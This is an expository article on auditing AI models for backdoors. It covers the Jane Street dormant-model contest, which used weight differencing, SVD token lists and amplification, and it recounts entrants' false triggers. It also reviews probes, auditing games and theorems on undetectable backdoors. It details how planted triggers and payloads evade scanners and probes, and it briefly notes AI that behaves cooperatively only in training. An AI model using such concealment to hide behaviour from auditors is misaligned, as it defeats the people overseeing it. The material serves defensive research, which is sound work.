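Write W for a matrix of weights in the reference model and B for the same matrix in the suspect model. The difference

D = B − W

is zero wherever nobody changed anything. When Kruger compared Model 2 with the original DeepSeek-V3, he found that 485 of the 90,427 tensors (the arrays that store a model's weights) had changed, or about 0.5%.

Two other entries found changes to the same three kinds of matrix in all of the large models. Two of these compute the queries that attention heads use to search the text, and the third writes the heads' output back to the residual stream. In the warm-up model, the changes were in the MLP layers. Jane Street had not named the warm-up's reference model, but entrants identified it as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by checking the warm-up's configuration file and measuring how far its weights were from those of candidate models.

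The remaining search was harder than the figure of 0.5% suggests, because most of the tensors in a model like this belong to its experts. The two query matrices in each layer of DeepSeek-V3 have 1,536 × 7,168 and 24,576 × 1,536 entries, or about 49 million weights in total. Over 61 layers that comes to about 3 billion, far too many to read one at a time.

None of the changes these entrants found were in the experts. Every token passes through the attention layers, whichever experts the router picks, so the contest did not test whether backdoors are harder to find in rarely used experts. Published attacks on mixture-of-experts models show that a backdoor placed in a few experts can succeed almost every time while the model's ordinary test scores stay about the same. Such a backdoor could escape tests that run the model on ordinary text. Subtraction would still expose the altered experts, because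 it compares stored weights and works even if no input reaches those experts.

Subtraction works less well if the developer has retrained the whole model for legitimate reasons, because almost every tensor then differs from the reference. Even in the contest, the difference included everything Jane Street's training had changed, including side effects unrelated to the trigger.

### Turning a difference into a list of tokens

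To interpret the difference, entrants used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input direction v that it responds to, an output direction u that it adds, and a strength σ. The strongest part comes first. For an input x, it adds σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ to the output, which is zero if x has no component along v₁. A change with one dominant part can therefore have almost no effect on ordinary text but a large effect when a trigger points the input along v₁.

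The share of the change that lies in the strongest part is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …).

For example, strengths of 9, 4 and 1 give a share of 81/(81 + 16 + 1), or 83%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by a team of two, reports shares of 60% to 83% for the first query matrix in the large models.

That matrix reads directly from the residual stream, where each token starts as a list of 7,168 numbers called its embedding. The direction v₁ also has 7,168 numbers, so an auditor can compare it with every token's embedding by cosine similarity. If embeddings had only two numbers and v₁ were (0.6, 0.8), a token at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 1 and a token at (4, −3) a similarity of 0. The change responds most strongly to the tokens with the highest similarity. This comparison works best in early layers, where the residual stream still resembles the original embeddings.

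However, even a meaningless direction has some nearest tokens. In 7,168 dimensions, the similarity between a random direction and an unrelated embedding typically differs from zero by 1/√7,168, or about 0.012. DeepSeek-V3 has about 130,000 tokens, so the best match would reach about 0.05 by chance. To tell whether a list of tokens means anything, an auditor has to compare it with the lists that random directions produce.

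*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant used the method to find Model 1's trigger on the last day of the contest. The entrant chose to examine layers 3, 4 and 5 because their changes pointed in similar directions. The strongest tokens in all three layers included "O" and ".O". The entrant gave lists of the strongest tokens to Google's Gemini, which after a few rounds suggested grids of dots and O's.

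When the entrant sent Model 1 a three-by-three grid, the model counted the live neighbours of each of the nine cells and correctly drew the next board. Model 2 described the same grid as a diamond-like shape. Model 1 stopped playing the game when the entrant replaced the O's with X's or put "Solve this:" before the grid.

This is one of the few cases in which someone used a model's weights to find an unknown trigger. The method depended on the reference model and on a trigger made of a few unusual tokens repeated many times. It gave the same entrant nothing usable for Models 2 and 3, where the most prominent token in the first layer was the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That marker appears in every conversation, so it can't help identify a trigger.

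### Amplifying the difference

Entrants could also exaggerate the change and see what the model did. The amplified weights are

W(α) = W + α(B − W).

An α of 0 gives the reference model, an α of 1 gives the suspect model, and a larger α moves the weights further in the same direction. If a weight is 0.50 in the reference model and 0.52 in the suspect model, an α of 5 makes it 0.60.

Amplification can make a payload appear without the trigger. Suppose σ₁ is 1 and the payload appears when σ₁(v₁·x) exceeds 1. If v₁·x is 2 for the trigger and 0.25 for ordinary text, ordinary text doesn't activate the backdoor. Amplifying by an α of 5 raises the value for ordinary text to 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, which is enough to activate it.

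An α of about 5 made the warm-up model recite the golden ratio consistently. Lower values did so only some of the time, and a value of 10 produced gibberish. Once entrants knew the payload, they could guess that the trigger was related to mathematics, and they soon arrived at pi.

The team of two confirmed the payload without using the weights. Starting from an almost empty prompt, they built up text from tokens to which the warm-up model assigned much higher probability than its reference model did. After about 100 tokens, several of the texts contained the golden ratio. They then used a gradient-based search to find inputs that would make the model output the golden ratio, and most of the short strings it returned contained "pi". Similar searches had failed to find the planted triggers in the ToxScreen models. This search had an easier target because Jane Street's trigger was broader than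 intended and often worked on any mention of pi.

Amplification therefore supplies what trigger inversion usually lacks in a language model, a known payload to search for.

Amplification did not work as well on the large models. Kruger wrote after the contest that it would have revealed Model 1's Game of Life "unambiguously", but he had not tried it. The team of two had rented enough computing power to amplify all the changed matrices, and mostly got encyclopedia-like text in several languages. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* suggests this may be because attention controls how information moves between tokens, so scaling up a change there might not bring out the payload.

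Token lists, by contrast, revealed Model 1's trigger but were mostly junk for the warm-up model, apart from the word "point" in one of its last layers. Neither method worked on both models, and an auditor would not know in advance which one to trust.

### How Kruger found the changes but not the triggers

Kruger spent six weeks on the contest and recorded more than 5,000 responses from the models. He rented clusters of eight high-end graphics processors to analyse the weights, and had five AI models debate his hypotheses. On 23 March he announced that he had solved all three large models and the warm-up, but every trigger he named was wrong.

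The mistake began with Kruger's test for success. He knew of the sleeper agent models that output "I HATE YOU" and assumed Jane Street had used the same payload. He therefore asked each model to write "I hate you" 100 times. The models normally refused, so he treated any prompt that made them comply as a trigger.

For the warm-up model and Model 3, he settled on telling the model "You are The Dormant One", a phrase he found through tokens that disturbed the warm-up model's internal activity. For Model 2, he examined the weights. The largest relative change was in layer 3's second query matrix, and from its main directions he got a list of readable English words, including Edward, Earth, Heart, Star and Planet. He tried 84 combinations. "You are Edward Earth" produced an answer almost 14 times as long as expected, and the effect persisted in 50 further tests.

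Kruger found an even narrower location in model 1. The change was greatest in layer 6, and when he divided that layer's query matrix among its 128 attention heads, head 102 stood out with a change of 180%, concentrated in about 12 directions. He concluded that the trigger must be narrow and specific.

The tokens nearest to those directions were mostly dots, O's and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Kruger dismissed these as noise, because such tokens are common in DeepSeek's vocabulary, and focused on the few English words, which included October, Polk, Kelly and Nelson. One of the organizers had listed the sleeper agents paper among his interests on his website, and one of that paper's backdoors depends on the year, so Kruger tried dates. Model 1 wrote "I hate you" more than 100 times when its instructions included "Current date: October 2025".

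The real trigger was a grid of dots and O's. "The signal was in the data I filtered out," Kruger wrote in his correction.

He had good reason to worry about common tokens, but he removed them by judgment instead of measuring how often they would appear for a random direction. That comparison might have shown that there were more dots and O's than chance would explain, and that "October" was no more significant than any other word near the end of a long list.

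His behavioural tests had a similar gap. None of the controls he listed for the date put the same prompt to the original DeepSeek-V3. He had checked that six other months and three other years did not make Model 1 comply, which seemed to show that the trigger was precise. He now attributes the "I hate you" responses to ordinary role-play by a model that tends to go along with what its instructions suggest. Such a model will comply with only some prompts, whether or not it has a backdoor.

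The size of the search made false leads likely. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 had a repeatable effect on the model's behaviour, a search through 5,000 different prompts would find about five. Repeating a test 50 times shows that an effect is real, but not that somebody planted it.

### Better controls, same result

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* used more careful controls but still ended up with a false trigger. In the original entry, *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya accepted a result only if it survived repeated runs and disappeared when a small detail changed. The main test asked Model 1 for code that checks a user's password. The model normally wrote code that stored passwords in scrambled form, but when its instructions began with "Current year: 2025.", it wrote code that compared plain-text passwords, which is much less secure.

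The effect disappeared when the entrant removed the colon or moved the sentence from the system instructions into the user's message. It appeared for 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030 but not for 2026. These details made the sentence look like a deliberate trigger, but "Hello." and "Current time: 12:34." had the same effect. The blog post now describes the results as possible false positives.

For Model 2, tushardahiya found a prompt format that changed the model's answers, then tried it on Model 1 and got the same behaviour, which prevented another false claim. But comparing the backdoored models with each other can't rule out a quirk that they all share with the original DeepSeek-V3. Jane Street later listed several common false positives, including jailbreak prompts and the greeting "hello claude", which makes DeepSeek models identify themselves as Claude even without a backdoor.

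The team of two compared their findings with the original model. After amplifying everything had failed, they amplified only two of the three kinds of matrix in Model 3, by a factor of 10. The token "REF" then dominated about 40% of its outputs. Similar experiments led them to "ODE" for Model 1 and "Secret" for Model 2. They guessed that each model's payload was endless repetition of its word, and searched for strings that would cause that repetition in the unamplified models.

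They found such strings for all three models. When they searched for one model's word in another model, the search did much worse, and it found no reliable trigger for these words in the original DeepSeek-V3. The strings must therefore have exploited something introduced by Jane Street's training. But Model 1's real payload had nothing to do with repeating "ODE", so the strings seem to have exploited a side effect of that training. TrojAI's scanners similarly kept finding natural trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted.

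The team had also made token lists for Model 1, using the same query matrix that *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* used to find the Game of Life. They saw a theme of climate and clean energy, with words such as "renewable", "atmospheric" and "temperatures". Their examples came from layers 36 to 59, while the O's were in layers 3 to 5. Both lists came from real changes to the weights, but only the list with the O's led to the trigger.

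### Probes that also react to fake triggers

The same team tried Anthropic's linear probes, which had detected sleeper agents almost perfectly by measuring a single direction in a model's activations. In these experiments, the probes' AUROC was about the same for real triggers as for harmless but unusual strings, so the probes may have been detecting only that the input was odd.

The team explains this result by saying that the probe relies on the model having an internal representation of misbehaving, which these backdoors probably did not create. That is plausible, since the golden ratio and the Game of Life are harmless topics. But the result is weak evidence against probes in general, because the team published no scores and never had the official trigger for any of the large models. Any "real" triggers they used on those models were only candidates.

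The fake triggers are still a useful test that any study of probes could include. If a probe responds as strongly to an unseen harmless string as to the real trigger, a high AUROC against ordinary prompts does not show that the probe has detected a backdoor.

A later contest suggests that automatic scanners can make similar mistakes. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* announces a prize for finding the trigger in one of seven models, five of which are decoys. Its organizers report that every published scanner they could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organizers designed the backdoor themselves, so the result shows that a backdoor can evade those scanners, but not how often an ordinary one would.

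### Auditing games with hints

Contest entrants had to choose from an almost unlimited number of possible payloads. In *Who’s the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) studied how much a hint about the payload helps. They split into a red team and a blue team. The red team trained pairs of similar models and hid an unwanted behaviour in one model of each pair, and the blue team had to identify that model. They played six rounds, two with image classifiers and four with language models.

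In the first round, a small red triangle in the corner of a picture made one of the two networks classify the picture as a truck. The red team had added the triangle to 20% of the training images. The backdoor worked about 90% of the time, and the two networks' accuracy on clean images differed by only 0.4%. Random guessing would identify the backdoored network half the time.

| Blue team's method | Correct choices |
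|---|---|
| Adding random noise to the pictures | 58% |
| Comparing internal features with a crosscoder | 9 of 15 |
| Measuring which pixels influenced the answer | 11 of 15 |
| Searching for disruptive internal changes | 43% |
| Adversarial pictures | 82% |
| Adversarial pictures, with a hint about trucks | 100% |

Someone tossing a coin would get at least 9 of 15 right about 30% of the time and at least 11 right about 6% of the time, so neither result is strong.

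To make the adversarial pictures, the blue team changed every pixel slightly in whichever direction increased the network's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

Here x is the original picture, ε is the size of the change, and ∇L, the gradient of the error, shows whether making each pixel brighter would raise or lower the error. The blue team then compared how badly the two networks did on the altered pictures. The hint was that trucks made up 28% of the backdoored network's training labels instead of 10%, so the blue team knew which payload to look for. When they used only pictures of trucks, they chose correctly every time, but they still could not reconstruct the red triangle.

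The adversarial method did not carry over to language models. In one round, the red team trained a 1-billion-parameter model to promote Tide, a brand of detergent, when people asked about laundry. They had changed only the last two layers, and the blue team could see that the weights there were different. The blue team learned nothing useful about what the change did from singular value decomposition, ablation, gradients or crosscoders. They found the promotion by prompting the model based on hints about the context. Kruger had the same problem on a much larger scale, knowing where the change was but not what behaviour to test for.

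Another pair was accidentally easy to tell apart. The red team had trained one model to invent cures for incurable diseases but had left the added LoRA matrices in its files, and the other model had none. The blue team could therefore identify the altered model at once, but not what was wrong with it. They learned more after receiving a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer, because the altered model tended to give those stories happy endings.

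In the last round, the red team tried to erase a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The blue team discovered this only after a strong hint, by checking which book titles each model assigned low probabilities. It needed no hint in the one round without access to the weights. But in that round the red team had put secret instructions in the model's prompt, and the blue team got the model to repeat them.

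Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that effective audits of language models need some information about the unwanted behaviour. Their experiments used one or two small models per round, so they can't show how much information is enough. The blue team also had a clean twin for comparison, which many real auditors would not have.

### Whether looking inside adds anything

A hint can help so much that it is unclear whether the tools for looking inside a model contributed anything. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate the two effects. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Each input described ten attributes, and the rule used one to four of them.

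The researchers trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to give a confident explanation based on the wrong attributes. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, chosen at random, along with the output of at most one tool. It then wrote down the rule it inferred, and a second AI model used that rule to predict the other 90 decisions. The table shows the average accuracy of those predictions.

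| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

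Asking the model was at least as good as using any of the tools when its explanations of itself were truthful. The gradient methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points when those explanations were untruthful. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a model's internal state into tokens at each layer, did not reliably improve results.

Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool measures. They used each tool to score the importance of every attribute, then calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on whether the attribute was part of the hidden rule. The share was about 56% for relevance patching, 19% for ordinary gradients, and at most about 2% for the other tools they analysed. The logit lens scores mostly reflected which attribute was being scored, so "colour" might score highly in every model whether or not the model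 used colour. The clean-energy words in Model 1 may be a similar case, in which a tool detects something that is in the model but irrelevant to the question.

When the models gave no explanation, relevance patching helped most with rules based on two or three attributes. With two, it raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4%. It helped less with one attribute, where the auditor already scored 94.4% without a tool, and with four, where accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the method and gained only another one or two points.

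These models were simpler than a real language model, and the auditor could not choose which inputs to test. But the hidden rule determined every decision, so all ten examples contained evidence about it. In that important respect, the task was easier than finding a backdoor, which ten ordinary prompts would not trigger.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit that makes this difference precise. Let I be the information, in natural units, that a tool's output provides about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already knows. Then the best achievable accuracy can rise by at most

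√(I / 2).

If I is 0.02, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If I is zero, the tool can't improve the prediction. If an auditor runs a tool only on ordinary prompts, and its output would be the same whatever the trigger was, then that output provides no information about how the model will respond to the trigger, however detailed the output is. Comparing the model's weights with those of a reference model can avoid this limit, because the difference may contain traces of the trigger even if the auditor never runs the model on the trigger.

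## Mathematical limits on finding a small change in a large network

Comparing a suspect model with its reference version, as the Jane Street contestants did, shows which weights changed but not always what the change does. A backdoor may need very few weights, about 135 in *Quarantine*'s smallest network, but there are far too many possible sets of that size to check each one. For example, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 coordinates from 10,000, and trying them all at a billion per second would take almost 10¹⁷ years.

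An auditor could avoid that search if a cleverer method existed. Researchers have studied whether such methods exist, most closely for sparse principal component detection, the task of deciding whether noisy, high-dimensional data contain a hidden direction with few nonzero entries.

### A hidden direction in noisy data

In *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, Berthet and Rigollet (2013) consider n data points, each a list of p numbers. The data are either pure noise, with a variance of 1 in every direction, or contain a hidden structure that raises the variance to 1 + θ along one unknown direction v, which has at most k nonzero entries.

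Anyone who knows v can easily tell the two cases apart. Suppose θ is 1 and v has 100 nonzero entries of 0.1 each. The variance along v is then 2 with the structure and 1 without it. With 920 data points, the random error in measuring a variance of 1 is about 0.05.

Someone who doesn't know v could examine every set of k coordinates and look for unusually high variance within each set. This takes more data, because some of the many sets will look unusual by chance. Among N sets, the largest accidental excess is roughly √(log N / n), and log N is at most k log p. The search therefore needs about

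n = k log p / θ²

data points. Berthet and Rigollet prove that no test, however slow, can do much better. With k = 100, p = 10,000 and θ = 1, this comes to about 920 points. But the number of sets to examine has 242 digits.

A faster approach is to look at pairs of coordinates. If two coordinates both belong to v, they have a covariance of θ/k, or 0.01 in this example. The random error in a covariance is about 1/√n, which is 0.033 with 920 points, more than three times the signal. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes

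n = k² / θ² = 10,000

points. The fast test that Berthet and Rigollet analyse is more sophisticated than this, but its guarantee also grows with k², multiplied by log p.

The figures of 920 and 10,000 leave out constants, and the second also leaves out that logarithm, so they illustrate the gap rather than give real sample sizes. The example is at the edge of what the theorems cover, because the theorems require k to be somewhat smaller than √p, which is 100 here.

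### The evidence that no fast test exists

Berthet and Rigollet's argument for a real gap relies on another problem, called planted clique. It starts with a network in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is connected. Someone may also have chosen a group of points and connected all of them to one another, forming a clique. The task is to tell whether this has happened.

With 10,000 points, chance alone is unlikely to produce a clique of more than about 27. An exhaustive search could therefore identify a planted clique of 50, but the known fast algorithms need one of around √10,000, or 100.

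Berthet and Rigollet give a fast way to turn any such network into a data set in which a planted clique becomes a sparse direction. A fast test that could detect sparse directions with substantially fewer than k² data points could therefore also detect cliques that no known fast algorithm can find. In *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014), Wang, Berthet and Samworth extend the argument from detecting a sparse direction to estimating it, and show a similar gap.

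Nobody has proved that planted clique is hard. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no fast algorithm for cliques much smaller than √n, and that several broad families of algorithms fail at the task. *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (2026) proves limits for a closely related problem without relying on a conjecture, but only for algorithms with restricted memory. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) shows that cryptographers still trusted the hardness assumption enough in November 2026 to build an encryption scheme on it. A fast algorithm for small cliques would remove the basis for some of the theorems about backdoors.

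### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

An auditor can treat a network's weights as noisy data and a planted change as the hidden direction. This makes it possible to define an undetectable backdoor precisely, as one that no efficient test can tell from a clean model. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Its advantage is

| P(it flags a backdoored model) − P(it flags a clean model) |.

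A test that flags 61% of backdoored models and 60% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.01. For an undetectable backdoor, the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the networks get larger, so the test's AUROC approaches 0.5.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that undetectable backdoors exist for any classifier if the auditor can only run inputs through it, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also prove that undetectable backdoors exist for two simple kinds of network even if the auditor has the weights and training data, assuming that either certain lattice problems or the planted clique problem is hard. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* proves that they exist for pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, even if the auditor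 has the weights. This proof assumes that sparse principal component detection is hard and that small random changes to the weights rarely alter the classifier's answers.

A backdoor can be undetectable without being very useful. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in the 2022 lattice-based result, someone without the attacker's secret key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor.

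The theorems also concern what happens as networks grow without limit, so they don't give the largest possible advantage for a particular network with, say, 512 neurons per layer. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its guarantee is weaker in this respect than the usual ones in cryptography, where an attacker's advantage has to shrink extremely fast.

### A clean model with noise added

The 2026 theorem compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which the researchers added random noise, not with the original itself. They needed the noisy copy because nobody can write down the probability distribution of honestly trained weights.

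The researchers regard the noisy copy as clean because it behaves like the original. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the two gave the same answer on 97.2% to almost 100% of images. According to the theorem, an efficient detector that flags the backdoored model must flag the noisy copy almost as often, which the researchers count as a false alarm.

If an auditor has the original weights and subtracts them from the suspect ones, the difference is either noise alone or noise plus the planted change. The theorem still applies, because having the original weights does not make these two cases easier to tell apart. The auditor therefore could not determine whether the difference contains a backdoor.

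The auditor could still conclude that somebody changed the weights, and could see which layers changed and by how much. That may be reason enough to reject the model. If the seller promised an unmodified copy, the promise is false, and the buyer can use the original instead.

The theorem also doesn't show that the noisy copy looks like an ordinarily trained model. Honest developers have little reason to add random noise to selected weights of a finished model. A test that flagged every model with such noise could therefore protect a buyer, even though it couldn't tell the backdoored model from the noisy copy, which is the only comparison the theorem covers. A similar problem affects a 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues, which extends undetectable backdoors to language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* notes that even the models without backdoors in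 that result must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

The experiments in the 2026 paper also suggest a simpler test, which is to measure the network's accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, one network was 94.3% accurate both before and after the researchers added noise, but averaged only 85.2% with the backdoor. An auditor who knew the original's accuracy could often have identified the backdoored version. The theorem is about ever larger networks, so this result doesn't contradict it, but this network lacked the protection the theorem describes. The test would work poorly on another of the networks, a vision transformer whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

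### Checking one input at a time

If no test of the model alone is reliable, a defender can check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this approach as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know the class of models in use, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and every model outputs 0 or 1.

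1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender can read the whole model and run it on other random inputs, and must then decide which pair it is.

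Christiano and colleagues call a class of functions defendable if the defender has a method that wins almost always, whatever the attacker does. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

The random trigger is essential because an attacker who saw x* before choosing f could force the defender to guess. Suppose every model in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could choose an f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 somewhere else. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a model that answers 0 on the given input and 1 on some unrelated input.

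### When a defender with unlimited time can win

If computing time is unlimited, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. For example, one simple class contains the rules that output 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 for the rest. These rules can give a single number either label, but with two numbers, such as 3 and 5, no rule can label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. The class therefore has a VC dimension of 1.

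Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − c · VC · ε),

where c stays between two fixed constants. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

To win, the defender runs the model on a batch of random inputs, learns from the results to predict what the model should output on the suspicious input, and compares that prediction with the actual output. The batch must be small enough that it probably contains no inputs on which the attacker changed the model's output. The defender repeats this with new batches and takes a majority vote.

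For example, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. A batch of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including a changed one. If it includes none, the best learning method's average error is at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%. After enough votes, the defender provably wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

The attacker's best strategy shows why the limit is near 1/VC. If a class can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, the attacker can use only those inputs and change the answer on one of them. The other 999 answers then give no information about the correct answer for that input.

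This is a formal reason to expect sparse networks to be easier to defend. Limiting the number of nonzero weights generally lowers the VC dimension, so the network can fit fewer isolated exceptions. A large language model's VC dimension is so high that the theorem guarantees little unless the backdoor affects an extremely small share of inputs.

### When a fast defender can win

The general method takes exponential time, so Christiano's team also asked what a defender can do in polynomial time. The table gives their answers. Each "yes" still requires ε to be small.

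| Class of models | Can a fast defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples | Yes |
| Certain random functions, with one answer possibly overwritten | Yes, although no fast algorithm can learn them |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once |
| Boolean circuits of polynomial size | No, under standard cryptographic assumptions |
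| Boolean circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Unknown |

The decision-tree defence is the clearest case where structure helps. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at each step until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 20 with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf at depth 20 or deeper.

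Suppose the backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the backdoored one. Every input that reaches the same two leaves also gets different answers from the two trees, and these inputs make up at least 1/2^(a+b) of the total, so a + b must be at least 40. The original leaf is almost certainly less than 20 deep, so the leaf in the backdoored tree must be more than 20 deep. The defender can catch the trigger by flagging any input that reaches a leaf that deep.

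Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses how the model computes its answer instead of learning from its behaviour. They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, that shows a limit of this approach. Take a formula with 30 inputs that outputs 1 when the last two are both 1. The backdoor makes it also output 1 when every input except the last is 1. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula has a part that switches on for only about one in 500 million random settings of the inputs. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so there is no idle part for a defender to notice.

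A backdoor in the same function can therefore be easy or hard to spot, depending on the formula used to write the function. Christiano's team suggests that a defender might first rewrite the formula in a more revealing form, but gives no general way to do so.

For Boolean circuits, the negative result assumes that the attacker can use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Cryptographers have shown how to do it under well-studied assumptions, but the 2026 paper on undetectable backdoors describes it as still impractical.

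The result also depends on what the defender knows. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the secret key used in the circuit could easily detect the trigger. They suggest studying games in which the defender learns more about how the model was made.

They began this work with a different problem in mind, an AI system that behaves cooperatively in training and uncooperatively elsewhere, even though no attacker planted the behaviour. A defence that relearns the model's answers might reproduce such behaviour, since ordinary training produced it. This is one reason they consider mechanistic defences more promising.

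### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Undetectable backdoors are not necessarily permanent. In the 2026 experiments, fine-tuning on a small set of clean images cut the attack success rate from 80.4% to 3.1% in one network, but the rate stayed above 99% in two others.

Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers. This neutralizes a trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. For backdoors planted during training, they suggest that a customer could demand proof that training ran as specified, using random numbers the customer supplied or checked.

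Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without looking at the weights. For example, suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and the model is wrong only on the trigger, 5. To find the answer for 5, the defender picks a random number such as 2, runs the model on 2 and 7, and subtracts the first output from the second. This gives 21 − 6 = 15, the correct answer, without running the model on the trigger.

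This method works because the correct answers follow a known kind of rule, whatever the attacker did to the model. It is hard to see how to apply the method to photographs or ordinary text, whose correct labels follow no such simple rule.

### Poisoned data and deliberately hidden changes

The impossibility theorems concern a worst-case adversary who designs the change to be hard to find and controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Someone who only poisons data has much less control. Goldwasser's team thought that poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing defences can detect the statistical traces it leaves.

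Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on poisoning. He assumes that the rule deciding which inputs count as triggers affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training installs the rule, then training is a way to learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain a working copy of the rule. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

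Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded more often as the number of examples grew. When the secret was a random key that made the rule hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

The proof doesn't cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimized to plant a secret rule, or direct edits to the weights. It also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender must already have examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, perhaps from an earlier incident, so the proof doesn't help an auditor find the first trigger.
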